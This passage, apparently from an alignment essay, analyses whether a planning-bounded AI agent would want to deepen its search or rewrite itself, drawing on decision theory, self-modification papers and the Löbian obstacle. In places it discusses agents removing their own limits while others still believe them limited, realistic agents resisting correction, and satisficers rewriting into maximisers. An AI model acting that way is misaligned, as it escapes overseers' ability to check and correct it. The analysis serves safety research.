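Suppose an agent can choose an act now, or first learn the answer to some question without losing anything and then choose. Good proved that learning first never has lower expected utility than choosing now, and has higher expected utility if there is any chance that the answer will affect the decision. The philosopher Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the proof in the 1920s, on two manuscript pages he never published.

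Suppose an agent can choose between a safe act with a utility of 3 and a risky act with an equal chance of yielding 10 or −6. The risky act has an expected utility of 2, so without more information the agent takes the safe act and gets 3. If a free signal always reveals how the risky act would turn out, the agent takes the risky act when it would yield 10 and the safe act otherwise. Its expected utility is then ½(10) + ½(3) = 6.5, so the signal is worth 3.5.

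For the general proof, let P(e) be the probability of answer e, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of act a given that answer. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all the answers, while an agent that learns first can pick a different act for each:

choosing now = max over acts of [Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)]

learning first = Σ P(e) × [max over acts of EU(a | e)]

The act the agent would choose now is still available after every answer, so whatever it chooses after a given answer is at least as good as that act, given the answer. Averaging over the answers preserves this inequality. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes this as comparing the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima, and the average of the maxima is never smaller.

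An imperfect signal can still be worth having. If it is right three times in four, the risky act is worth 6 after good news, and listening first is worth ½(6) + ½(3) = 4.5. If it is right only 55 per cent of the time, the risky act is worth 2.8 even after good news, which is less than the safe act's 3. The agent then takes the safe act whatever it hears, so the signal is worth nothing.

### How far planning resembles information

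Planning brings in no new evidence. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes looks at the same board throughout. Standard decision theory treats an agent as already knowing everything that follows from its beliefs, so in that theory the agent gains nothing by planning.

Skyrms shows that Good's theorem can cover pure thought all the same, if the agent regards the coming change in its opinions as a way of learning. Formally, for any claim q and any probability x:

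probability now of q, given that the agent will later give q probability x = x

The agent trusts its later opinion, whatever that opinion turns out to be. Ulysses did not trust his. He expected the Sirens' song to convince him, wrongly, that the rocks were harmless, so he arranged beforehand to be unable to act on that belief.

Thinking can also help an agent only if it doesn't already know what it will conclude. In the example of the two jobs, an agent that was already certain a deeper search would favour the large job could take that job at once, without spending resources on the upgrade.

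The proof needs two more assumptions. One is that finding out the answer doesn't change the available acts or their values. Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. In Schwarz's example, a reader learns who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography, which spoils the novel. Planning can break this assumption by taking time. If someone else took the large job while the agent was upgrading, the agent would recognise the job's value too late.

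The other assumption is that the agent will choose well once it has the answer. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly and then picks the worst available act. An agent about to replace its planner cannot assume that it will choose well, and the same is true in Tarsney's version of the argument.

Even free and accurate observation might do harm. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with no markings and a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions. A glance shows the hand's position only to within one place. The agent can buy a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the position is an odd number, or a similar bet on even. Before looking, it considers odd and even equally likely, so it buys neither bet. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The same happens wherever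 the hand is, so an agent that looks first always loses 60 cents.

Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers disagree about whether a glance provides this kind of evidence. If it does, an estimate can lead to the wrong choice every time even though it is always nearly right. Planners also depend on estimates that are only nearly right, so it matters whether the remaining errors would change the decision.

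### The price of thinking

Good's theorem is about free information, and computation is rarely free. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of rational metareasoning, meaning the choice of what to think about and for how long. They treated a computation as an act with a value of its own. Roughly:

value of a computation = expected gain from the better choice it leads to − cost of the time and resources it uses

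The agent in the earlier example should give up at most 3.5 for the perfect signal, at most 1.5 for the one that is right 75 per cent of the time, and nothing for the one that is right 55 per cent of the time.

However, judging computations one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the planner in the two-jobs example could add its two extra steps of depth separately, with 0.5 deducted for each. It learns nothing new from the third step, so adding that step alone is worth −0.5. Adding both steps takes the agent from 3 to 9, a gain of 6. An agent that added depth only when the next step's benefit made up for the deduction would stay at depth 2.

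The opposite mistake is to keep thinking because each further thought seems worthwhile. Skyrms points out that an agent that always accepted free information would never act if more were always available. In one of his cases, a demon who is good at predicting the agent has put money under whichever of two boxes she expects the agent not to choose. As the agent inclines towards one box, the other looks better, so the agent may go back and forth without ever choosing. If never choosing means getting nothing, the agent would do better to pick a box at once. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate a strategy of deliberation as a whole, including the chance that it leads to no decision.

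None of this is a serious objection to Omohundro, whose resource balance principle already implies that an agent should stop planning when computation would do more good elsewhere. But extra planning depth can make decisions worse even when it takes no extra time or resources, which is a harder problem for the claim that better planning is always useful.

### Deeper plans from a poor model

The further ahead a planner looks, the more it relies on its model of the world. Jiang and colleagues explain the danger of looking too far ahead as a form of overfitting, in which a learner with too many possibilities to choose from picks one that fits chance patterns in its data.

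"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" counts the policies, or complete rules for what to do in each situation, that could be best under some possible model of what actions lead to, with the rewards fixed. When the planner's discount factor is 0, only one policy can be best, which is to take the highest immediate reward everywhere (provided there are no ties). As the factor rises and the planner looks further ahead, the set of policies that could be best can grow but not shrink. A problem with ten situations and two actions has 1,024 policies, and in all but trivial cases at least 256 of them could be best when the factor is high enough. A planner with a long horizon therefore has many more ways to be misled by a model built from little data.

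Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a planner loses compared with the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

Here γₑ is the discount factor used for scoring and γ is the one used for planning. R is the largest reward in a step, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, N is the number of candidate policies, and n is how many times the agent has observed the result of each action in each situation. The term before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as γ rises. The term after it is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows as γ rises but shrinks with more data. The sum of the two is usually lowest at an intermediate value of γ.

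To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten situations and two actions. For each problem they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour. A planner then found the best policy for the model estimated from each data set, using various discount factors. On average, the best factor was between about 0.4 and 0.65, although the policies were scored with a factor of 0.99. By the usual conversion, the planner did best with a horizon of two or three steps, while the scoring horizon was about a hundred. The best factor rose as the data sets grew.

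Lefebvre and Durand find a similar effect when an agent can't fully observe its situation. They generated 10,000 random problems with ten situations each, then merged situations so that the agent could no longer tell some of them apart. The more situations they merged, the sooner extending the planning horizon stopped changing the best policy. When the agent couldn't tell any situations apart, considering only the current step was already optimal.

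They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the longest horizon gave the best results. With a little noise, shorter horizons could do better, and with a lot of noise no agent learned the task. These agents acted from learned policies and did not search, so the horizon was how far ahead training credited an action for later rewards. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about search depth than the results from planners.

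The same problem can make the upgrade harmful in the two-jobs example. Suppose the agent's model forecasts that the large job will pay 10, but such jobs actually pay 2 on average. The depth-4 planner takes the large job, and the agent ends up with −1 + 2 = 1. Without the upgrade, its shorter search would have kept it from acting on the bad forecast, and it would have taken the small job and received 3. The upgrade helps only if the large job actually pays more than 4 on average.

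Forecasts can do this kind of damage even if they are correct on average. Suppose a deeper search finds several large jobs, each really worth 2, and the model forecasts each one independently at 10 or −6 with equal chance, so that the forecasts average 2. Whenever at least one forecast is 10, the planner takes that job and gets 2 when it could have had 3. This happens half the time with one such job and about 97 per cent of the time with five. In the example of Good's theorem, learning whether 10 or −6 would occur was valuable because both were real possible outcomes. Here the forecasts differ only because of random errors, so a planner that compares more options is more likely to find one that looks good by chance.

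An agent that knew where its forecasts were unreliable could search less deeply there. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a planner that learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each situation and sets its horizon accordingly. This planner learned good policies more efficiently than the systems it was compared with. Jiang and colleagues got close to the best fixed horizon for each amount of data by testing candidate horizons on data the planner hadn't used.

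Removing a bound is different from always searching to a greater depth. An agent that can choose its depth case by case, and chooses well, loses nothing by having more depth available. The upgrade in the two-jobs example instead replaces a depth of 2 with a depth of 4 for every decision.

Even with an accurate model, an agent doesn't necessarily need a long planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues later studied this case and identified features of a problem that limit the loss from shallow planning. One, as Lefebvre and Durand explain, is how much the agent's actions affect which situation comes next. If the actions have no effect on it, the agent can treat each step separately and lose nothing.

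### When the search itself goes wrong

A planner that knows the rules of its environment perfectly can still choose worse moves by looking further ahead. The computer scientist Dana Nau showed around 1980 that this effect, now called lookahead pathology, occurs in a class of two-player games. It arises because a search can magnify the errors in a game program's estimates of the positions where the search stops.

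Suppose a program judges whether each position is a win or a loss for itself, and each judgement has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. It can judge the current position directly, or it can look ahead to its two possible moves and the opponent's two replies to each, and judge the four resulting positions. If it looks ahead, it counts the current position as a win when at least one of its moves leads to positions it judges to be wins after both replies.

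If all four resulting positions are really wins, the search goes wrong only if the program misreads at least one position after each of its moves. The chance of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 4 per cent, so looking ahead has reduced the error. But suppose one move leads to two wins and the other to two losses. The current position is still a win, because the program can choose the good move. A single misreading after that move is almost always enough to make the current position look lost, so the chance of error is 0.19 × 0.99, or about 19 per cent, nearly double what it was without looking ahead.

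Whether deeper search helps depends heavily on how closely the values of neighbouring positions are related. Nau found that it led to worse play in a board-splitting game where random marks on the board decide the winner, so knowing the value of one position helps little in predicting the value of the next. In chess, positions a few moves apart tend to be similarly good or bad, and programs generally play better when they search deeper. *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?*, a 2010 paper by Nau and several colleagues, reported that even chess endgames contain some situations where deeper search does harm, though this is far from showing that it usually does.

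A shortage of computation can have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a method that samples possible futures instead of examining all of them, on the RockSample benchmark. The planner had an accurate simulator and could sample 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures before each move. With each number of samples, it earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth rose as the number of samples increased. An agent that planned deeper with the same amount of computation could therefore do worse, so it would have more reason to want greater depth and more computation together than greater depth alone.

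Language models that write out their reasoning before answering offer a looser comparison. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues devised tasks on which several models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one task, irrelevant details in a simple counting question distracted Claude models more as their reasoning grew longer. In another, models had to predict students' grades, and with longer reasoning some began to rely on misleading factors instead of sensible ones. The researchers were looking for failures, and longer reasoning often helps with difficult mathematics and programming. A longer chain of reasoning need not look further into the future, so these results don't show that deeper planning can reduce accuracy.

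### When others know about the limit

Good's theorem does not account for other agents who might change their behaviour in response to what the agent knows. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which a player does better by staying ignorant. In one version, Ann chooses between Top and Bottom while Ben chooses between Left, Middle and Right. Either Middle or Right, with equal chance, is lucky for Ben, and the other gives him nothing.

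| Ann's choice | Ben plays Left | Ben plays his lucky column | Ben plays his unlucky column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Ann 1, Ben 1 | Ann 1, Ben 1.5 | Ann 1, Ben 0 |
| Bottom | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 0, Ben 3 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

If neither knows which column is lucky, Ben plays Left, because guessing between the other two gives him less on average. Ann can count on this, so she plays Bottom and each gets 2. If Ben knows the lucky column, he always does better by playing it. Ann knows that he knows, so she protects herself by playing Top. Ben then gets only 1.5, so he would turn down the information even if it were free.

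The game works the same way if Ben has to find the lucky column by planning. A planning bound that keeps him from finding it is worth 0.5 to him, but only because Ann knows about it. If he could remove the bound without her noticing, she would still play Bottom and he would get 3. An agent that benefits when others believe it is limited has a reason to maintain that belief, but it has a reason to keep the limits only if others can check whether they are still there.

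In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. A negotiator who visibly has no authority to make concessions may get better terms than one who could give way. Similarly, a threat is useless against someone who cannot receive it. Suppose a rival demands 2 from the agent now and threatens to make it lose 8 in four steps' time. A depth-4 planner would give up the 2. A depth-2 planner with an edge estimate of zero would not foresee the loss and would refuse. A rival that knew this, and had nothing to gain from carrying out the threat, would have no reason to make it.

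Other people may also have planned around the agent's current choices. In one of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks someone would pick unaided. That person can then read a note that names the box with the dollar and is right 90 per cent of the time. Ignoring the note is worth a dollar if the psychologist is reliable, whereas following it is worth 90 cents on average. Similarly, an operator who knows that an agent plans two steps ahead may give it tasks that need only two. An agent that planned further ahead with a slightly faulty model could do worse at those tasks.

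### When an agent would want more depth

An agent that understood its situation would judge the upgrade by the average actual results of each planner's choices, not by either planner's forecasts. For the upgrade to be worth making, something beyond the reach of the agent's current search must affect its goal, and the agent's estimate of value at the edge of that search must be wrong enough to change a decision. The agent's model must also be reasonably accurate that far ahead, and the agent needs enough computation to search that far well. Other agents must also not respond to the deeper planner in ways that outweigh its gains.

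These conditions depend little on what the agent wants, except that its goal must reach beyond the present search. That supports Omohundro and Bostrom, who argue that the incentive does not depend on a particular goal. But the conditions depend heavily on the agent's environment and its other abilities, so they do not support the claim that the incentive exists in nearly all situations. Whether a bounded agent could tell that the conditions hold is a separate problem.

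The conditions can also change over time. The best planning horizon in Jiang and colleagues' experiments grew with the amount of data, and the best search depth grew with the amount of computation. An agent with a crude model may do just as well, or even better, by planning only two steps ahead. If its model improves but the limit stays the same, the limit will start to hurt its performance, and the agent will then have a new reason to remove it.

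## Can a bounded agent judge what an enhanced version of itself would do?

An agent that would benefit from deeper search might be unable to tell, because it has to judge the deeper planner with its current one. This is a problem for premise 5 of the argument for removing a planning bound, which requires the agent's own calculations to rank removing the bound above its other options.

### The depth-2 planner's verdict

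In the two-job example, the upgrade costs 1 in the first step. The depth-2 planner sees one step further, where the best payment it finds is 3 from the small job. With an edge estimate of zero, it scores the upgrade at −1 + 3 = 2. Taking the small job immediately scores 3, so the agent does that and misses a plan worth 9.

Knowing more about its successor would not help this agent. If it correctly predicted that the depth-4 planner would start the large job, it would score the upgrade at −1, which is even further from the true value.

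A different edge estimate can reverse the decision. Suppose the agent assigns a value of about 10 to any unfinished task that an upgraded planner is working on, and zero to everything else. The upgrade now scores −1 + 0 + 10 = 9, so the agent chooses it. This works only if the estimate reserves that value for upgraded planners. If the agent also assigned 10 to a large job that its present planner had started, it would start the large job immediately and have no reason to upgrade.

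| How the depth-2 planner estimates what follows | Score of the upgrade | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Expects its present planner to choose next; edge estimate of zero | 2 | Takes the small job |
| Expects the depth-4 planner to start the large job; edge estimate of zero | −1 | Takes the small job |
| Assigns 10 to unfinished tasks, but only under an upgraded planner | 9 | Buys the upgrade |
| Assigns 10 to an unfinished large job under any planner | 9 | Takes the large job at once, for 10 |

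To buy the upgrade, then, the agent must believe that deeper planners do better, even though it can't foresee how. Its estimate can be rough, since any value above 4 would make the upgrade look better than the small job. But the estimate has to depend on whether the upgrade works, because an agent that assigned 10 to anything labelled an upgrade would buy a defective one just as readily.

### Valuing thought before knowing its result

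An agent might get such a belief from doubts about its own estimates. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models a bounded agent that, before choosing, can examine an option more closely by distinguishing ways it might turn out. The agent has to decide whether this is worthwhile before it knows which distinctions it will find. The model assumes a reflection principle, under which the agent's present value for an option equals the average of the values it expects to assign after more careful thought. Skyrms relies on a similar condition for probabilities.

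A depth-2 agent could satisfy this principle and still want the upgrade. Suppose it values the large job at 0 because it thinks a deeper search is equally likely to show that the job is worth 10 or −10. After the upgrade, it would take the large job in the first case and the small job in the second. The upgrade is then worth

−1 + ½(10) + ½(3) = 5.5

which is more than 3. If the small job remains available as a fallback, the upgrade is worth buying whenever the chance of finding a job worth 10 is above one in seven.

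The agent in the original example cannot reason this way. It has a single number for each position at the edge of its search and no record of how unreliable that number is, so it treats an estimate of zero like a known value of zero. If it kept a range of possible values instead, it could have reason to search further without knowing anything specific about the large job. It would also need grounds to think that a deeper search would give better estimates, and deeper search often doesn't when the agent's model is poor.

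### Three ways to value a changed future

When an agent imagines its future after changing itself, it has to make assumptions about who will make the later choices and which goal will be used to judge them. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter formalise these assumptions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action includes both what the agent does in the world and the policy or utility function it will have from the next step on. The agent can make any such change at any step, and it adds up utilities between 0 and 1, discounting later ones.

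They compare the hedonistic and ignorant agents described earlier with a third kind, the realistic agent:

| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to make later choices | Attitude to changing itself | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Either | In favour | Comes to care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent | Damages itself |
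| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have | Against | Resists correction |

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would use the command, because every future would then be worth 1/(1 − γ), the highest value possible, however badly it played.

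An ignorant agent imagines its present planner making the next choice, which is the mistake in the first row of the table for the two jobs. It would be as indifferent to a free upgrade as to a free change that ruined its planner.

A realistic agent would not use the command in the chess game, because it wants to win and can predict that its later self would have no reason to play well. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by its original utility function. If a new policy would act worse in a situation the agent might reach, the agent could get higher expected utility by taking the same action in the world and keeping its old policy, so an optimal agent would not choose the new one. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's actual choices can lead to, so a new policy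 could still behave badly in others.

The theorem doesn't settle whether a bounded agent would buy the upgrade, because it concerns an agent with an optimal policy, which has no better plan to find. An optimal agent could still accept changes that leave its choices just as good, such as a faster program that does the same thing. A depth-2 planner can follow the realistic rule and still go wrong. In the second row of the table for the two jobs, it judges by its present goal and correctly predicts the new planner's choice, but it scores the upgrade at −1 because its calculation stops before the payment arrives.

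The model also assumes that the agent knows which actions will change it and what the changes will do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues say that future work should have the agent learn the consequences instead. But they warn that realistic agents may modify themselves to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. Giving up exploration would be a serious loss for a bounded agent that could discover the value of deeper planning only by trying it.

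### How small errors can grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak ask whether the theorem about realistic agents still holds when the agent is slightly imperfect. The agent's initial policy is within ε of optimal, meaning its expected discounted utility from the first step is at most ε below the best possible. The agent can then replace its policy at every step.

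They measure the damage at step t by comparing what the current version can expect to earn from then on with what the original version would have earned from the same situation. On average, the loss is at most

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor. The proof is short. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent evaluates it at step 1. The initial policy is within ε of optimal, so γ^(t−1) × δ can be at most ε, and δ can be at most ε / γ^(t−1). The second term is a ceiling, because an agent cannot lose more than the most it could have earned.

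With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the upper bound on the loss starts at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps. It is about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and reaches its maximum of 10 at about step 67. Steeper discounting lowers the maximum but makes the bound rise faster. With γ = 0.5, the bound reaches its maximum of 2 by step 9.

An agent can actually do about this badly. Tětek and colleagues construct a series of policies, each of which selects the next as its successor. With the same numbers, the agent takes an action worth 1 at each of the first 66 steps and an action worth 0 at every step after that. At step 1, everything from step 67 on has a discounted value of only about 0.0096, so giving it up is within the permitted error. At step 67, though, the agent loses everything it could still have earned.

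By the standards of the agent at step 1, this is a small mistake. Tětek and colleagues say the deterioration matters if people care about the agent's long-term performance and introduced discounting only for convenience, for example because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. This could easily be true of an agent with a planning bound, because its designers may have limited its planning to save computation while still wanting good results later.

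Errors of knowledge behave differently. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly according to what they believe, but have one of three faults:

- The utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. The loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers.
- The agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε. The loss is then at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65.
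- The discount factor is too low. The limit on the loss depends on how far it is from the correct factor.

Some of these losses are larger than 0.01 from the start, but none grows as the agent modifies itself. The agent judges every new policy by the same nearly correct beliefs and never adopts one that looks worse by them, so being able to modify itself does not make the worst case any worse.

A planning bound doesn't fit clearly into either group. It resembles a discount factor that is too low, since both make the agent neglect later rewards. But an agent with a constant discount factor ranks the same two futures the same way today and tomorrow. A depth-2 planner with an edge estimate of zero may not, because it ignores a reward in the third step until it has moved forward a step, then counts it in full. The reassuring result about low discount factors therefore doesn't cover it. This planner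 would accept a reward of 1 to be replaced by a version that would work normally for one more step and then stop for good, because the loss falls beyond its planning depth. The same cut-off can also hide the benefit of a good upgrade.

Tětek and colleagues describe only the worst case and don't claim that most imperfect agents deteriorate like this. They assume that:

- the agent can change itself in any way at any step;
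- its utility function neither rewards nor punishes the changes themselves, and the changes have no direct effect on the environment;
- no person corrects its goals, knowledge or behaviour;
- the agent is separate from its environment and changes itself only through special actions;
- it can earn between 0 and 1 at each step, discounts at a constant rate and runs indefinitely.

They expect that a weaker ability to self-modify could lead to similar results over a longer time, but have not proved it. They also leave open whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to change itself. In their model this knowledge might not help, because the agent would make the same kind of error when reasoning about its own errors.

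### Proving that a successor is safe

An agent that can't foresee a deeper planner's choices might still be able to prove something about all of them, such as that none will be harmful. Proof is attractive because small risks add up over many changes. If an agent replaces itself 1,000 times, with a one in 1,000 chance of losing its goal each time, its chance of still having the goal at the end is only about 37 per cent.

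LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this, known as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. To approve the successor without checking its every future action, the agent could try to reason as follows:

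1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. If the successor has proved that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent may be able to establish the first step by studying the successor's code. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the second step, even though the agent already relies on the same axioms. Löb showed that if a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. An agent that could prove the second step for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones, which is impossible if its axioms are sound.

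The agent can sometimes prove the second step for a successor with weaker axioms. But if that successor built another in the same way, the axioms would have to weaken again, so each generation could prove less than the one before. A successor with stronger axioms is even harder to approve, because it may rely on claims the agent can't prove.

Deeper search doesn't require new axioms, but the obstacle arises even when the axioms stay the same. The agent could check each of the successor's proofs before allowing the action it justifies. The deeper planner would then only advise the old agent, which might be all the agent needs.

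An agent may find it easier to compare a successor with itself than to prove that the successor is safe. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an online post, considers programs that can win or lose a game over many steps. A program X is built so that it can't lose in one step. It accepts a successor Y only if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. If the axioms are sound, Y can't lose in one step either. X therefore can't lose in two steps by handing over to Y, so Y can't lose in two steps, and so on. Under this rule, X accepts itself and some modified versions of itself. The rule lets X accept a change, but gives it no reason to prefer a deeper planner to the one it has.

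*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a program that must decide whether to accept proposed changes to an agent. It proves that if neither the proposals nor their running time is limited, no such program can always reach a decision, accept every improvement, and accept nothing else. The difficulty comes from proposals whose behaviour depends on the decision. For example, a proposed planner could work out whether the program will accept it, then perform badly if the answer is yes and well if the answer is no, so either decision would be wrong.

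This planner is unusual, and the problem disappears if the list of proposals is known and finite and the test scores each one over a limited period. The test can then try them all and find any improvement by that score. But the score might be the wrong one. A test that used the depth-2 planner's two-step totals could judge every proposal correctly by those totals and still reject the upgrade in the two-jobs example.

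Updateless decision theory chooses a policy in advance instead of deciding afresh after each observation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove that an agent following it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its beliefs are consistent and it knows everything that follows from them. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal note, tries to extend this to agents that have to learn what their options are worth. Under several further conditions, the apparent gain from self-modification is at most the sum of the agent's errors, and the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. This bound is more hopeful than the worst case that Tětek and colleagues found. But a modification in this model only fixes what the agent will do after some later observation, not how far ahead it searches, so the result doesn't show whether a bounded agent would want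 to plan further ahead.

The Löbian obstacle matters only to an agent that insists on proof. Such an agent might refuse a good upgrade, much as Salib expects agents to refuse if they fear misaligned successors. A maximiser, by contrast, needs only to believe that the upgrade will probably turn out well.

### Learning the value of depth from experience

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) considers agents that choose actions by predicting their results with a learned model of the world. With limited computing resources, such an agent can only approximate the value of each action, and more resources would improve the approximation. But the agent can't tell how much they would help by looking ahead, because it would have to work out what it would compute with more resources while using only the resources it has. It could perhaps simulate a larger version of itself slowly, but the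 world would keep changing while the simulation ran.

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to look back at its own record. For each past step i, it adds up the utility it has received from then until the present step t:

observed value = (uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i)uₜ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The division corrects for recent actions having had less time to pay off. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has received a utility of 1 in each of three steps. The sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Dividing by 0.271 gives 10, which is what the sum would be if the same utility continued forever.

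The agent then learns a model that predicts these values from its actions, and chooses the action with the highest predicted value. Hibbard calls this a self-modelling agent. It plans only one action ahead, and its edge estimate of everything afterwards is a value learned from its own history. The estimate doesn't assume that the agent will stay the same, so it can include benefits of an upgrade that the agent couldn't calculate by looking ahead. Hibbard expects agents that take account of their limited resources to try to get more resources, which supports Omohundro's prediction for agents of this design.

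Hibbard uses chess to show how this could apply to planning depth. Ferreira (2013) found an approximate relationship between a chess program's search depth and its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. Someone who knows this relationship can estimate how well a deeper program will play before anyone builds it, without knowing any of its moves. The depth-2 planner lacks this kind of belief.

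Competition can also make the value of computing resources easy to observe. Hibbard ran simulations of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player used a table to learn its opponent's habits, and the table grew when the player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually had all the table space and the other could never recover. The players didn't choose to seek larger tables, but an agent that kept records of such games would have plenty of evidence that larger tables help. More frequent random moves made the contest stable, so the advantage depended on predicting the opponent.

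In the two-jobs example, a self-modelling agent would need a record that included different planning depths. Suppose it had done the task many times at depth 2 and earned 3 each time, but had occasionally searched to depth 4 and earned 10. It could learn to expect about 10 from a depth-4 planner and would buy the upgrade. An agent that had always searched to depth 2 would have no results from other depths to compare.

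Experience with smaller increases could even mislead the agent. At depths 1, 2 and 3, it takes the small job and earns 3. An agent that had tried all three depths would have good evidence that deeper search makes no difference, even though searching to depth 4 would. Chess programs are easier to predict because their strength tends to increase more steadily with depth.

One successful upgrade might also be weak evidence that the next will work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers agents that combine a fixed language model with software they can modify. It describes two cases with the same starting agent, tests and successful first upgrade. In one, the agent has a chance of improving further, while in the other, no later change affects its performance. If nothing is known about how changes affect the agent, the first success isn't enough to tell which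 case it is in.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from chance results. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that self-improving systems choose changes to themselves on limited evidence, as when a coding agent keeps editing a program until it passes the tests it can see. If an agent tries 20 useless upgrades and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to help, the chance that at least one appears to help is about 64 per cent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds that an agent that keeps expanding its own capacity could eventually become unable to learn anything general from limited feedback. An agent that had learned from experience to value enhancement could then become worse at learning when to stop.

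An agent can use evidence from outside its own experience. If it had never searched beyond two moves but had read Ferreira's study, it could expect deeper search to improve its chess. It would still have to judge whether its other tasks resemble chess, where each extra step of planning tends to help a little, or the two jobs, where the first extra step doesn't help at all.

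## Does a bound last when the agent can rewrite itself or build another agent?

An agent that starts out with no reason to remove its planning bound could acquire one later if it can rewrite its own code. It might change its decision rule or its objective, and the new one might favour deeper planning. It could also leave its own planner unchanged and get another agent to do the planning.

### Satisficers that become maximisers

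Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. It may therefore have reason to remove a planning bound, even if its target is low enough to reach with the bound in place.

His satisficer wants paperclips and has a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. A maximiser with the same utility function always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Therefore:

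expected utility with a maximiser in charge ≥ expected utility with a satisficer in charge

Armstrong argues that if a satisficer has found a strategy that reaches its target, a maximiser in its place would reach the target too, unless other agents penalise maximisers. When the strategy is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach the target.

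So far, this shows only that a satisficer would find the change acceptable. BruceyB, a participant in the discussion, gave a case in which the change is the only acceptable option. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

| Sally's choice before the toss | If she loses | If she wins | Expected paperclips |
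|---|---|---|---|
| Stay a satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Become a maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |

As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9 paperclips because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected number of paperclips is therefore 8.5, which is below her target. Becoming a maximiser raises it to 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

She could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy before the toss, including a commitment to refuse the first prize. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer able to do this would often behave like a maximiser anyway. If its computing power were limited, it might still rewrite itself in case it couldn't work out every strategy in advance. Another participant points out that such an agent would still be closer to a satisficer than a maximiser is, because it could choose freely among strategies that meet its target.

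Sally also sees an advantage in changing only if she looks past the toss and the first prize to the second prize. A planner that can't look that far ahead would miss the advantage, just as the depth-2 planner misses the payment for the large job.

The same reasoning applies to planning depth. Suppose a satisficer in the two-jobs example has a target of 5 and has learned from experience that the upgrade is worth about 9, but its search finds nothing better than the small job. The upgrade is then the only acceptable option it knows of. With a target of 3, both the small job and the upgrade are acceptable, and the agent's choice may depend on which it considers first. So a low target allows the agent to keep its bound but gives it no reason to.

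### Where the target belongs

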